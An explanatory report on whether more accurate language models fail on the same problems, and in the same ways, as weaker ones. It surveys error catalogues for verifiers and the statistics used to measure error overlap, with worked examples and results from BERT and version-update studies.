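# Whether stronger language models make the same kinds of reasoning errors as weaker ones

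## What it would mean for two models to make the same mistake

Large language models make mistakes on problems that take several steps of reasoning, such as mathematics, programming and planning. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, but those that remain may be some of the same mistakes or ones the old model never made. We can't tell which from the number of mistakes alone. The difference matters because researchers use the mistakes of existing models to train other models that check reasoning. If the next model makes different mistakes, these checkers may miss them.

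The stronger of two models is the one with higher accuracy on the task in question, regardless of their size or age.

### Generators, verifiers and error catalogues

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At zero the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it draws at random, so the same problem can produce a different solution on each run. Models do better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a format known as chain of thought. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) further trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on school word problems.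 It solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out the steps and 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly. Each step builds on the ones before it, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the end. Newer reasoning models write much longer chains. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models also check results, backtrack and try alternatives, so they can still reach the right answer after an error in the middle.

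A generator is a model that writes solutions to problems, and a verifier is a model that judges whether a solution, or a step of it, is correct. To train a verifier, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the one the verifier ranked highest became the answer. Many recent verifiers are general language models that reason about a solution in writing and then give a verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier's performance by its true positive rate, which is the fraction of correct solutions it accepts, and its true negative rate, which is the fraction of incorrect solutions it rejects. A verifier that accepts everything has a true positive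 rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero.

Marking by the final answer gives credit to solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. A process reward model is a verifier that learns from solutions with a label on each step, and it scores each step of a new solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Three steps with scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.2 would give about 0.19. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some models with the same name instead estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. The Math-Shepherd dataset uses this idea and, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, labels each step with the fraction of continuations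 from it that reach the correct answer. The two measures can disagree, because a wrong step will score well on the second if the generator usually recovers from it.

An error catalogue is a collection of model mistakes, labelled by place or type, that researchers use to train or prompt verifiers and models. Researchers build test sets for verifiers in the same way. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses solutions that twelve open models of the Qwen and LLaMA families wrote to mathematics problems from school to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution. They stopped there because it is unclear whether a valid deduction from a false result counts as correct. The team discarded solutions on which no three out of five annotators agreed, about 30% of the material. The final set holds 3,400 solutions.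 Among solutions with a correct final answer, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to the school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set, so checking only final answers would have missed many errors.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies failures reported in the literature by the kind of reasoning involved and by whether the failure is fundamental to the models, specific to an application, or a matter of robustness.

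Such a catalogue contains only errors that the sampled models make. PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, all from one generator built on GPT-4. They selected most of these solutions because their process reward model at the time rated them highly despite their wrong answers, so the dataset also reflects that verifier's blind spots. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) rate the generators behind five earlier collections as "weak" or "weak-medium". They drew their own solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 because, they argue, verifiers must recognize the subtle mistakes of the most capable models. Their collection will also become outdated as models improve. Planting errors in correct solutions avoids this dependence on the sampled models, but Pandit and colleagues object that planted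 errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

The obvious remedy is to collect the data again. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's practice as a loop in which researchers generate labelled data, train the process reward model, use it to improve the generator, and gather new data from the improved generator. Each round takes a lot of work when humans do the labelling. *Hard2Verify*, for example, took more than 500 hours for 200 solutions. It is therefore worth knowing how much of an old catalogue remains useful for a new model, which depends on what counts as the same mistake.

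### Five senses of "the same mistake"

One of the word problems that Cobbe and colleagues print concerns a kennel with three German Shepherds and two bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a bulldog eats 3. How much food does the kennel need in a week? The answer is 147 kilograms. Two versions of GPT-3, one with 6 billion parameters and the other, clearly more accurate on these problems overall, with 175 billion, both got it wrong:

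| | Correct | 6 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Shepherds | 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 | 5 × 7 = 35 | 5 × 7 = 35 |
| Bulldogs | 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 | 2 × 7 = 14 | 3 × 7 = 21 |
| Total | 147 | 49 | 56 |

The printed examples were picked partly for variety, so they illustrate the distinctions and are no guide to how often each case occurs.

In the loosest sense, two models make the same mistake when they fail on the same problem, as they did here. This sense is the easiest to measure at scale because it only requires marking each answer right or wrong. However, two inaccurate models will share many failures by chance, and a fair measure has to account for that.

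In a stricter sense, two models make the same mistake only if they give the same wrong answer, which these models did not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this by taking only the questions that both models get wrong and counting how often their wrong answers match. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, random choices among them would match a third of the time. An accidental match is much less likely when the answer is a number and there are no options to choose from, so a match is better evidence of a common cause, though it doesn't prove that the models reasoned the same way. A model that forgot to multiply by seven would answer 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 21, and a model that worked out only one bulldog's food for the week would also answer 21.

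In a third sense, two models make the same mistake when their steps contain the same type of error. Both models wrote 5 × 7 for the German Shepherds and left out that there are three of them. For the bulldogs, the smaller model multiplied dogs by days and left out the amount of food, while the larger one multiplied food by days and left out the number of dogs. Whether that is one type of error or two depends on how narrowly the types are defined. "Leaves out a quantity that the problem gives" covers both steps, while "leaves out the number of animals" covers only the larger model's. The annotators for ProcessBench had a list of four kinds of error to look for (mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors), but they did not have to record which kind they had found, because the team judged that sorting the errors was intractable. The bulldog steps show the difficulty, since each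 could be classed as a misunderstanding of the problem or as a missing condition.

Li and colleagues try to avoid this problem by defining each type by how a step relates to what earlier steps established. Their eleven types include deriving a result again, abandoning a hypothesis that could still succeed, and deriving something that the established results do not permit. They apply the scheme to logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning tasks. If it were extended to the kennel example, both solutions would probably fall under the last of these three types, and the scheme would not distinguish them.

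Annotators could disagree even about where an error occurs. The line 5 × 7 = 35 is correct for a single German Shepherd, so an annotator who reads it that way will place the smaller model's first error at the line about the bulldogs and the larger model's first error later, at the total.

Both wrong solutions are single runs at temperature zero, so they don't show whether either model made a mistake in a fourth sense, which requires it to fail every time the problem is sampled. Cobbe and colleagues also sampled 100 solutions at a higher temperature from generators of the same two sizes, with less further training, and had a verifier choose among them. The chosen solution was correct at both sizes, so both generators could solve the problem at least some of the time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually sample each question at least 30 times and separate the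 part of a model's error that recurs from the part that varies between runs. Suppose the correct answer is 147, and a weaker model answers 49 in all 30 runs, while a stronger one answers 147 in sixteen, 56 in eight and 49 in six. Some pairs of runs would show the two models giving the same wrong answer, but a majority vote over the runs would correct only the stronger model. Song and colleagues make a related distinction between decisive failure and performance that looks adequate but is unstable, though they mostly mean instability caused by small changes to the task.

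For someone building a verifier, the most important question may be whether the same check catches both errors. Redoing the arithmetic with a calculator catches neither error in the kennel solutions, because every multiplication and addition is right. Checking that each number in the problem appears somewhere in the working catches both. Checking units catches only the smaller model's error, because two dogs times seven days does not give kilograms, whereas the larger model's 3 kilograms a day times seven days does. A trained verifier can also catch one error and miss the other, but it comes with no description of what it tests for. Cobbe and colleagues found that verification worked well even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator, and suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics to distinguish between solutions from a given generator. Those heuristics may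 or may not work on solutions from a different generator.

### What could happen to the errors of a stronger model

The stronger model might fail only on problems that the weaker model also failed. A catalogue of the weaker model's errors would then cover every problem the stronger model still gets wrong. Many of its entries would be obsolete, which wastes effort but does little harm. Whether the remaining entries help depends on whether the two models' errors also match in the stricter senses, because a label on the step 2 × 7 is of limited use when the stronger model writes 3 × 7 instead.

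The types of mistake could also stay the same while their proportions change. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that larger models made fewer arithmetic mistakes, although such mistakes remained common at every size. If a catalogue of 100 errors contained 60 calculation errors and 5 unsupported deductions, and the next model's errors were mostly unsupported deductions, every label would still be correct, but the catalogue would have only five examples of the new model's main error. Its owners could give those five entries more weight or collect more like them without starting again.

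The remaining possibility is that the stronger model makes types of errors that are not in the catalogue. A verifier could still catch some of them if it learned in training what sound reasoning looks like, and not just what the listed errors look like. Testing this would require new solutions from the stronger model and annotators who can identify the errors in them, because the old catalogue has no examples of these types.

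These outcomes can occur together. A stronger model may fail on only some of the problems that a weaker model fails on, and fail on them in a new way. Broad error categories will make new errors look like old ones.

### What makes a model stronger

A model may be stronger because it has more parameters, has had more training, reasons at greater length before answering, or belongs to a later generation. Some evidence suggests that these differences do not all affect its errors in the same way. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with more variable errors in every setting they measured, while the effect of size depended on the difficulty of the question. More training can make a model more accurate in any one run but less varied across runs. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model over 100 passes through the same data, the share of problems it solved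 with a single guess rose almost steadily, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell.

Comparing two generations of models most closely matches the situation of a developer who has a new model and a catalogue of an older model's errors. But size, training data, training method and reasoning length often change together between generations, so the comparison can show that the errors changed but not which of these factors caused the change.

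## How error overlap between a weaker and a stronger model is measured

In the loosest sense, two models make the same mistake when they fail the same problem. Any measure of this overlap can be calculated from four counts: the problems that both models fail, that only the weaker fails, that only the stronger fails, and that neither fails. Researchers in different fields have built statistics from these counts, sometimes using different names for the same quantity or one name for different quantities, so it helps to calculate them all from the same numbers.

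Suppose that a weaker and a stronger model each attempt the same 1,000 problems once:

| | Stronger model right | Stronger model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model right | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Weaker model wrong | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The weaker model's accuracy is 60% and the stronger model's is 80%. Here the weaker model solves 50 of the 200 problems that the stronger model fails, but with the same accuracies this count could be anything from 0 to 200. At 0, the stronger model's errors are nested, meaning that they are a strict subset of the weaker model's errors. At 200, the stronger model's errors are all new, because the weaker model solves every problem that the stronger model fails. If the two models' errors were independent, the count would be about 120, because the weaker model would solve 60% of those 200 problems, matching its overall accuracy.

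### Counting new errors

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, call the probability that the weaker model is right and the stronger model is wrong the dominance probability. In the example it is 50/1,000, or 0.05. They studied image classification, where a model assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. They compared 66 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Every pair had a dominance probability under 0.09, and 76% of pairs were under 0.05. They also calculated that models with independent errors and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% would have dominance probabilities between 0.12 and 0.18. The image classifiers were therefore much closer to nested than independent models would be, but we can't infer from this whether language models are.

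The dominance probability fell as the accuracy gap between two classifiers grew, and Mania and Sra infer from this that more accurate models dominate weaker ones more fully. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because the dominance probability cannot exceed the stronger model's error rate and so must shrink as that model approaches perfect accuracy.

The share of new errors is more informative for someone with a catalogue of the weaker model's errors. It is the fraction of the stronger model's errors that the weaker model did not make. Here that is the same 50 problems out of 200, or 25%. If the two models' errors were independent, the share would equal the weaker model's accuracy, 60%.

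When the stronger model rarely errs, the dominance probability can be small even if a large share of that model's errors are new. For example, a second pair of models could have accuracies of 90% and 98%, with 15 of the 1,000 problems solved only by the weaker model and 5 solved by neither. The dominance probability is then 0.015, but 15 of the stronger model's 20 errors, or 75%, are new. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) warn about this case in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*. They score a replacement model by the fraction of the old model's successes that it keeps and by the fraction of its errors that the old model also made. The second score is one minus the share of new errors. The second pair scores 98.3% and 25%, so someone who saw only the first score would think the replacement had changed almost nothing.

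Shares based on few errors are imprecise. If we treat the problems as a random sample and 50 of 200 errors are new, the 95% confidence interval for the share of new errors runs from about 20% to 31%. If 15 of 20 are new, it runs from about 53% to 89%. More accurate models make fewer errors, so they need larger test sets for the same precision.

### Negative flips

When the stronger model is an updated version of the weaker one, researchers use the term "negative flip" for a problem that only the older version solves. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from two generations of Qwen models. Judy teaches 5 dance classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The older model correctly answered $7,425 for the week, and the newer one answered $2,925. The newer model's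 answer is the total for 13 classes, so it probably counted only one weekday instead of five.

The term "negative flip rate" has two definitions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of negative flips by the number of test items, which gives the dominance probability, 5% in the first example. Sheng and Lu divide the number of negative flips by the number of items the old model solved, which gives 50/600, or 8.3%. Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate, which divides their negative flip rate by the rate that independent errors would produce. In the first example this is 0.05/0.12, or about 42%.

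Even retraining the same model produces negative flips. Yan and colleagues report that two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152, trained from different random starting points, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, each copy got 5.2% of the test images wrong that the other got right. Each copy was wrong on 21.7% of the images overall, so about 24% of its errors were new relative to the other copy. That is close to the 25% in the first example, where the stronger model is 20 points more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues found a similar share, about 22%, when they retrained a much simpler model on the same credit-score data. So a share of new errors in this range does not show that a model has acquired new weaknesses.

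Averaging the outputs of many networks removes much of this effect. In another of the Yan experiments, 6.4% of test images flipped from right to wrong between two trainings of a smaller network. Between two ensembles of many such networks, 1.7% flipped, although the error rate only fell from about 30% to 26%. Most of the original flips were therefore due to chance in training.

### Error consistency and its ceiling

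Another approach is to measure how often two models agree, counting both the problems they both solve and those they both fail. In the first example they agree on 550 + 150 problems, or 70%. Mania and Sra give an identity that links agreement to the dominance probability:

agreement = 1 − accuracy gap − 2 × dominance probability

The models disagree on the problems that only one of them solves. The stronger model alone solves 250 problems and the weaker model alone solves 50, so the accuracy gap is 200 problems. The disagreement is the gap plus twice the 50, or 300 problems, and the identity gives an agreement of 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70.

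Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two accurate models agree on most problems whatever their errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this in order to compare human and machine vision. They first calculate the agreement that independent errors would produce, which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. In the example this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. They then apply Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two people who sort the same items, and call the result error consistency:

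error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the example, this gives (0.70 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.32. A value of zero means the models agree as often as they would if their errors were independent. Positive values mean they agree more often than that, and negative values mean less often. Geirhos and colleagues stress that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

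The formula has a maximum of 1, but two models of unequal accuracy cannot reach it. With perfect nesting, the models in the example would still disagree on the 200 problems that make up the accuracy gap. Their agreement would be 0.80, and their error consistency (0.80 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.55. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that comparisons often overlook this ceiling, and recommend comparing models of matched accuracy, which is impossible when comparing a weaker model with a stronger one. A moderate value can therefore occur with either perfect nesting or many new errors. If both models had an accuracy of 80%, the same error consistency of 0.55 would mean that about 36% of each model's errors were ones the other did not make.

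The table shows each measure for the first example, along with the values it would have at the same two accuracies if the models' errors were independent and if they were perfectly nested.

| Measure | Calculation | Example | Independent errors | Perfect nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance probability | 50 / 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Share of new errors | 50 / 200 | 25% | 60% | 0% |
| Negative flip rate, among problems the weaker model solves | 50 / 600 | 8.3% | 20% | 0% |
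| Relative negative flip rate | 0.05 / 0.12 | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Agreement | 700 / 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Error consistency | 0.14 / 0.44 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.55 |

All six can be calculated from the dominance probability and the two accuracies. For instance, error consistency divided by its ceiling is 0.32/0.55, or about 58%, which is one minus the relative negative flip rate. Readers can therefore work out the share of new errors from any study that reports error consistency and both accuracies, even if the study doesn't report that share.

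Klein and colleagues also interpret error consistency between two equally accurate models as the fraction of outcomes that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. When the accuracies differ, the fraction depends on which model copies. In the example, the stronger model would have to copy 29% of the weaker model's outcomes, or the weaker model 44% of the stronger's.

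Error consistency works poorly near perfect accuracy. It is undefined when both models are perfect and zero when exactly one is, regardless of the other's errors. It is also imprecise. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, more than a third of the distance between independence and perfect nesting in the example. They recommend estimating the interval by bootstrapping, which recalculates the statistic on many random resamples of the items.

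### Taking the chosen answers into account

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure for multiple-choice questions that treats different wrong answers as disagreement. They used it to argue that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

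CAPA uses the same formula as error consistency but changes both kinds of agreement. Suppose first that each model simply picks an option. Observed agreement is then the fraction of questions on which they pick the same one. Expected agreement assumes that each model has its actual accuracy and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. With accuracies p₁ and p₂ and k options per question, it is

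p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

If the 1,000 problems in the example had four options each, expected agreement would be 0.48 + 0.08/3, or about 0.507. Error consistency is 0.32 regardless of which wrong answers the models choose on the 150 problems that both fail. CAPA is about 0.39 if they choose the same wrong answer on all 150, 0.27 if they match on 90, and 0.19 if they match on 50, the number expected if they chose at random among the wrong options.

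The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. In the expected agreement, p₁ and p₂ become the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. In one of their examples, two models give 49% and 51% to the two options of a question, but in opposite order. Comparing only their top choices would record complete disagreement, whereas the probabilistic agreement is about 0.50.

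Because CAPA uses the models' probabilities, it can be low when the models are unsure, even if they are identical. If two identical models give 70% to the correct option on every two-option question, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.58, so their CAPA is zero. CAPA also cannot reach 1 when the models' accuracies differ. In the four-option example, it would be about 0.59 even if the stronger model erred only on questions the weaker model also missed and gave the same wrong answers.

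### Errors that come from sampling

Variation between runs can make an error look new when it is not. Suppose two models each solve a problem 90% of the time. If each attempts it once, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the weaker model is right and the stronger model is wrong. On 1,000 such problems, the stronger model would make about 100 errors, and about 90 of them would look new, even though the two models are equally reliable on every problem. In the first example, if 300 of the 1,000 problems were of this kind, chance would account for about 27 of the 50 apparently new errors.

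Sheng and Lu set the temperature to zero, which makes the count of flips repeatable but doesn't show how often each model would solve a problem at a higher temperature.

Running each model several times on every problem gives a better comparison. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) does this with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than the measurement error. The index divides the change by its standard error and counts the change as reliable if the ratio exceeds 1.96. With the usual standard error for a difference between two proportions, a drop from 9 successes in 10 runs to 7 gives a ratio of about 1.2, which could easily be chance. A drop from 9 to 4 gives about 2.8. Across 1,000 problems on which nothing had changed, this threshold could still flag up to roughly 25 as reliable declines by chance.

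### Errors that come from the answer key

Some recorded errors come from mistakes in the answer key, and these can make up a larger share of a stronger model's errors. If the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 problems, a model that solves all 20 correctly is still marked wrong on them. Those 20 could account for up to 10% of the errors of a weaker model with 200 recorded errors, and up to 40% for a stronger model with 50.

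Mistakes in the answer key can raise or lower the measured share of the stronger model's errors that are new, meaning errors on problems the weaker model got right. Suppose the stronger model has 50 recorded errors, but 20 of them are correct answers marked wrong because the key is faulty. If 15 of the 30 real errors are new, the true share is 50%. If the weaker model also solves the 20 faulty problems correctly, both models are marked wrong on them, and the measured share falls to 15/50, or 30%. If the weaker model instead gives the key's wrong answers, it is marked right, so all 20 count as new errors and the measured share rises to 35/50, or 70%.

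Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and how the chance of success on each item depends on it. The audit flags an item when the answers are better explained by the chance of matching the key falling with ability than rising with it. It flagged 5% of the items overall. The rate was under 1% on multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks, one of them based on the school word problems of Cobbe and colleagues. It was 4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14% on the knowledge questions of JudgeBench, a test for models that judge answers. The highest rate, 32%, came from a set where the key records which of two chat replies is better, so it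 is weak evidence about reasoning problems. Even low rates matter for strong models, because a model with 98% accuracy makes only 20 errors on 1,000 items, and five faulty items could account for a quarter of them.

As a check, GPT-5.4, a language model, reviewed the arguments for and against the recorded answers. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Items were flagged when strong models disagreed with the recorded answers, and GPT-5.4 is also a strong model, so it may favour the same answers.

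*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten standard test sets. Its own audit reviews only the items that at least one of several strong models gets wrong according to the label. This is an efficient way to correct labels for a study of error overlap, because it covers every case where one of those models gave a correct answer that was marked wrong. It does not catch wrong labels that all of the strong models agree with.

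A grader can mark an answer incorrectly even when the answer key is correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates faults in the benchmark from faults in the grader, which occur mainly when an automatic rule fails to match a correct answer written in an equivalent mathematical form. Sheng and Lu excluded solutions that reached the output length limit, because the grader would mark an unfinished solution wrong and could falsely record a negative flip.

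Removing every item that an audit flags would create a different bias. Land and Bikel note that their method cannot distinguish a wrong answer key from a question on which weaker models guess almost at random while stronger models settle on the same plausible wrong answer. They treated all six flagged GPQA Diamond questions as false alarms of this kind, since experts had written and checked the answers. On such questions, stronger models make real errors that weaker ones make less often, so someone who can solve the problem needs to check each flagged item before it is discarded.

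## Whether stronger models fail on a subset of the same problems

Stronger models fail mostly on problems that weaker models also fail. But when researchers compare two models problem by problem, they usually find some problems that only the weaker model solves. Some of the stronger model's errors on these problems are due to chance and would disappear if researchers retrained or reran the models. Others persist, and only those are evidence against the idea that a stronger model's errors are a subset of a weaker model's.

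### Separating lasting regressions from noise

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* using BERT, an older family of language models that classify text and don't write out solutions. The main task was judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The other two were judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2) and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). None of these requires a chain of reasoning, so the study matters here mostly for its method.

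Comparing one model of each size can be misleading, because retraining a model also changes which items it gets wrong. In one such comparison, BERT-Large was wrong and the smaller BERT-Base right on 4.5% of all MNLI items. BERT-Large's average error rate was about 16%, so about 28% of its errors were on items BERT-Base got right. However, two copies of BERT-Base trained from different random starting points disagreed on 10.6% of items. If the disagreements split evenly, about 28% of each copy's errors were on items the other got right. The larger model therefore seemed to make no more new errors than a retrained copy of BERT-Base would.

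To reduce this noise, Zhong and colleagues trained BERT at five sizes. At each size they pretrained ten models on general text from different random seeds, then finetuned each one (trained it further on the task) five times. This gave them 50 models of each size per task, so they could measure how often models of each size got an item right. They looked for items on which this accuracy fell as size grew.

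Even with 50 models, some items will show a drop from small to large models by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers formed two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. If the larger models are no worse on an item, a big drop is at least as likely between the mixed groups as between the small and large models. Any excess of big drops between the small and large models must therefore come from items on which the larger models really are worse.

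Models finetuned from the same pretrained model are not independent, so for their strictest estimate the researchers combined the five finetuned versions of each pretrained model into one. On MNLI, BERT-Large was then at least 40 percentage points less accurate than BERT-Mini, the smallest model, on 4.2% of items. The mixed groups differed by that much on about 0.35%, so BERT-Large was worse on at least 3.9% of items, although its overall accuracy was about 10 points higher. Across the three tasks, the minimum ranged from 1% to 4%. These are lower bounds because the method misses small declines. With the same models, a standard statistical test for many simultaneous comparisons found declines on only 1.9% of MNLI items.

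Wrong labels explain some of these cases. One of the researchers examined reversed items, which BERT-Mini almost always got right and BERT-Large almost always got wrong. These were mixed with ordinary items, and the researcher didn't know which were which. On MNLI, the researcher judged the label correct for 66% of the reversed items and 86% of the ordinary ones. The gap was wider on the other two tasks. Many reversals remained after an adjustment for wrong labels, and a second researcher reached the same conclusion. Neither researcher could see a pattern in the correctly labelled reversals.

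### A single scale of difficulty

If every model found the same problems hard, a more able model would simply get further up the same list. Item response theory, which the previous section introduced as a way to find faulty answer keys, turns this idea into a formula. In its simplest form, each model has one number for ability and each problem has one number for difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

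A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% if it is three units above.

The extreme case is a Guttman pattern, in which chance plays no part. Each model solves every problem up to its own level of difficulty and none beyond it, so the stronger model's failures are a subset of the weaker model's. A looser version requires only that the stronger model be at least as likely as the weaker one to solve each problem. The stronger model can then still fail some problems that the weaker one happens to solve.

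Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, tested whether language models fit the looser version. They wanted to shrink test sets to a few representative problems, and part of their mathematical argument assumes a single scale. They ran 20 models on each of four multiple-choice test sets: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and Winogrande. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the models' answers, then plotted each model's success rate against difficulty. Each curve started high, dropped around a certain difficulty and stayed low, and the drop came at a higher difficulty for stronger models. They conclude that more able models solve a superset of the problems that less able ones solve, "up to noise".

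The plots from Huang and colleagues rule out large departures from nesting, such as two models with equal scores solving entirely different halves of a test. But the curves are moving averages, so they show how many problems of a given difficulty a model solves, not which ones. If a stronger model failed 4% of the easy problems that a weaker model solves, its curve would start at about 96% instead of 100%. That difference is hard to see on a plot and looks the same as a few random slips. The plots are therefore compatible with regressions as common as those in BERT.

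The shortened test sets give some further evidence that difficulty carries over between models. For MMLU-Pro, 388 of the 12,032 questions were enough to estimate a new model's score to within 1.2 percentage points on average. When Huang and colleagues chose the questions using only the weaker 75% of models, their estimates of the strongest models' scores were off by an average of 3.2 points across their test sets. The error was 3.0 points when they chose the questions using stronger models and estimated the scores of weaker ones. But these are errors in total scores, and an estimate can get the total right while being wrong about which problems the model fails.

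Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single scale cannot describe a test that mixes separate skills. If half the questions test language and half test mathematics, two models with the same score may fail on quite different questions. When a test has several official measures, Huang and colleagues shorten it separately for each one.

### New errors after a version update

Sheng and Lu's study of version updates reports the counts that smoothed curves leave out. They compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters and released between December 2023 and April 2025. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (the GSM8K school word problems from Cobbe and colleagues and the harder MATH set) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). None of the models used a separate reasoning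 phase, and they answered the multiple-choice questions without writing out any steps.

The table shows the results on two of the tests. Sheng and Lu define the flip rate as the fraction of the old model's solved problems that the new model fails. The share of new errors was calculated for this report from their counts and accuracies.

| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro flip rate | MMLU-Pro new errors | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K flip rate | GSM8K new errors |
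|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 32% → 31% | 29% | 13% | 79% → 84% | 8% | 41% |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28% → 29% | 28% | 11% | 42% → 55% | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 42% → 44% | 29% | 22% | 91% → 94% | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 33% → 42% | 27% | 16% | 82% → 91% | 4% | 37% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 29% → 44% | 25% | 13% | 50% → 85% | 5% | 17% |

The GSM8K shares are approximate and probably a little low. The calculation uses all 1,319 problems, but Sheng and Lu left out solutions that reached the length limit, so it somewhat overcounts the new models' errors. This could change the shares a lot on MATH, where long solutions are more common. For the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 15% new errors on MATH, but the true figure could be much higher.

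Qwen 3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 word problems that Qwen 2.5 had solved, but those 31 made up almost two in five of its roughly 82 failures. On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the new models failed more than a quarter of the questions the old models had solved, but they made so many errors overall that these questions were a small share of the total.

On MMLU-Pro, the flip rate stayed between 25% and 29% whether the update lowered accuracy by 0.6 points or raised it by 14.2. It varied more on MATH, between 5% (the update to Qwen 3) and 55% (the Mistral update). The old Mistral model had solved only 449 of the 5,000 MATH problems.

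All ten shares in the table are between about a third and just over half of what independent errors would produce. The figure for the two copies of BERT-Base was about 35%, so most of these updates changed the set of failed problems more than retraining BERT did. But the tasks are different, and lucky guesses add to the flips on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, where the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, the new versions got wrong between 29% and 47% of the questions the old versions had answered correctly.

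The programming tests also produced many new errors, but the samples were small. On HumanEval, the update to Qwen 3 introduced 15 of the new model's roughly 37 errors (about 40%), while the Mistral update introduced 10 of about 100.

Sheng and Lu mainly studied whether these flips could be predicted. They measured how well various signals ranked lost problems above kept ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On HumanEval, it ranged from 0.80 for the update to Qwen 3 to 0.42, worse than chance, for the Gemma update. On programming and the harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same solution often helped. No signal worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

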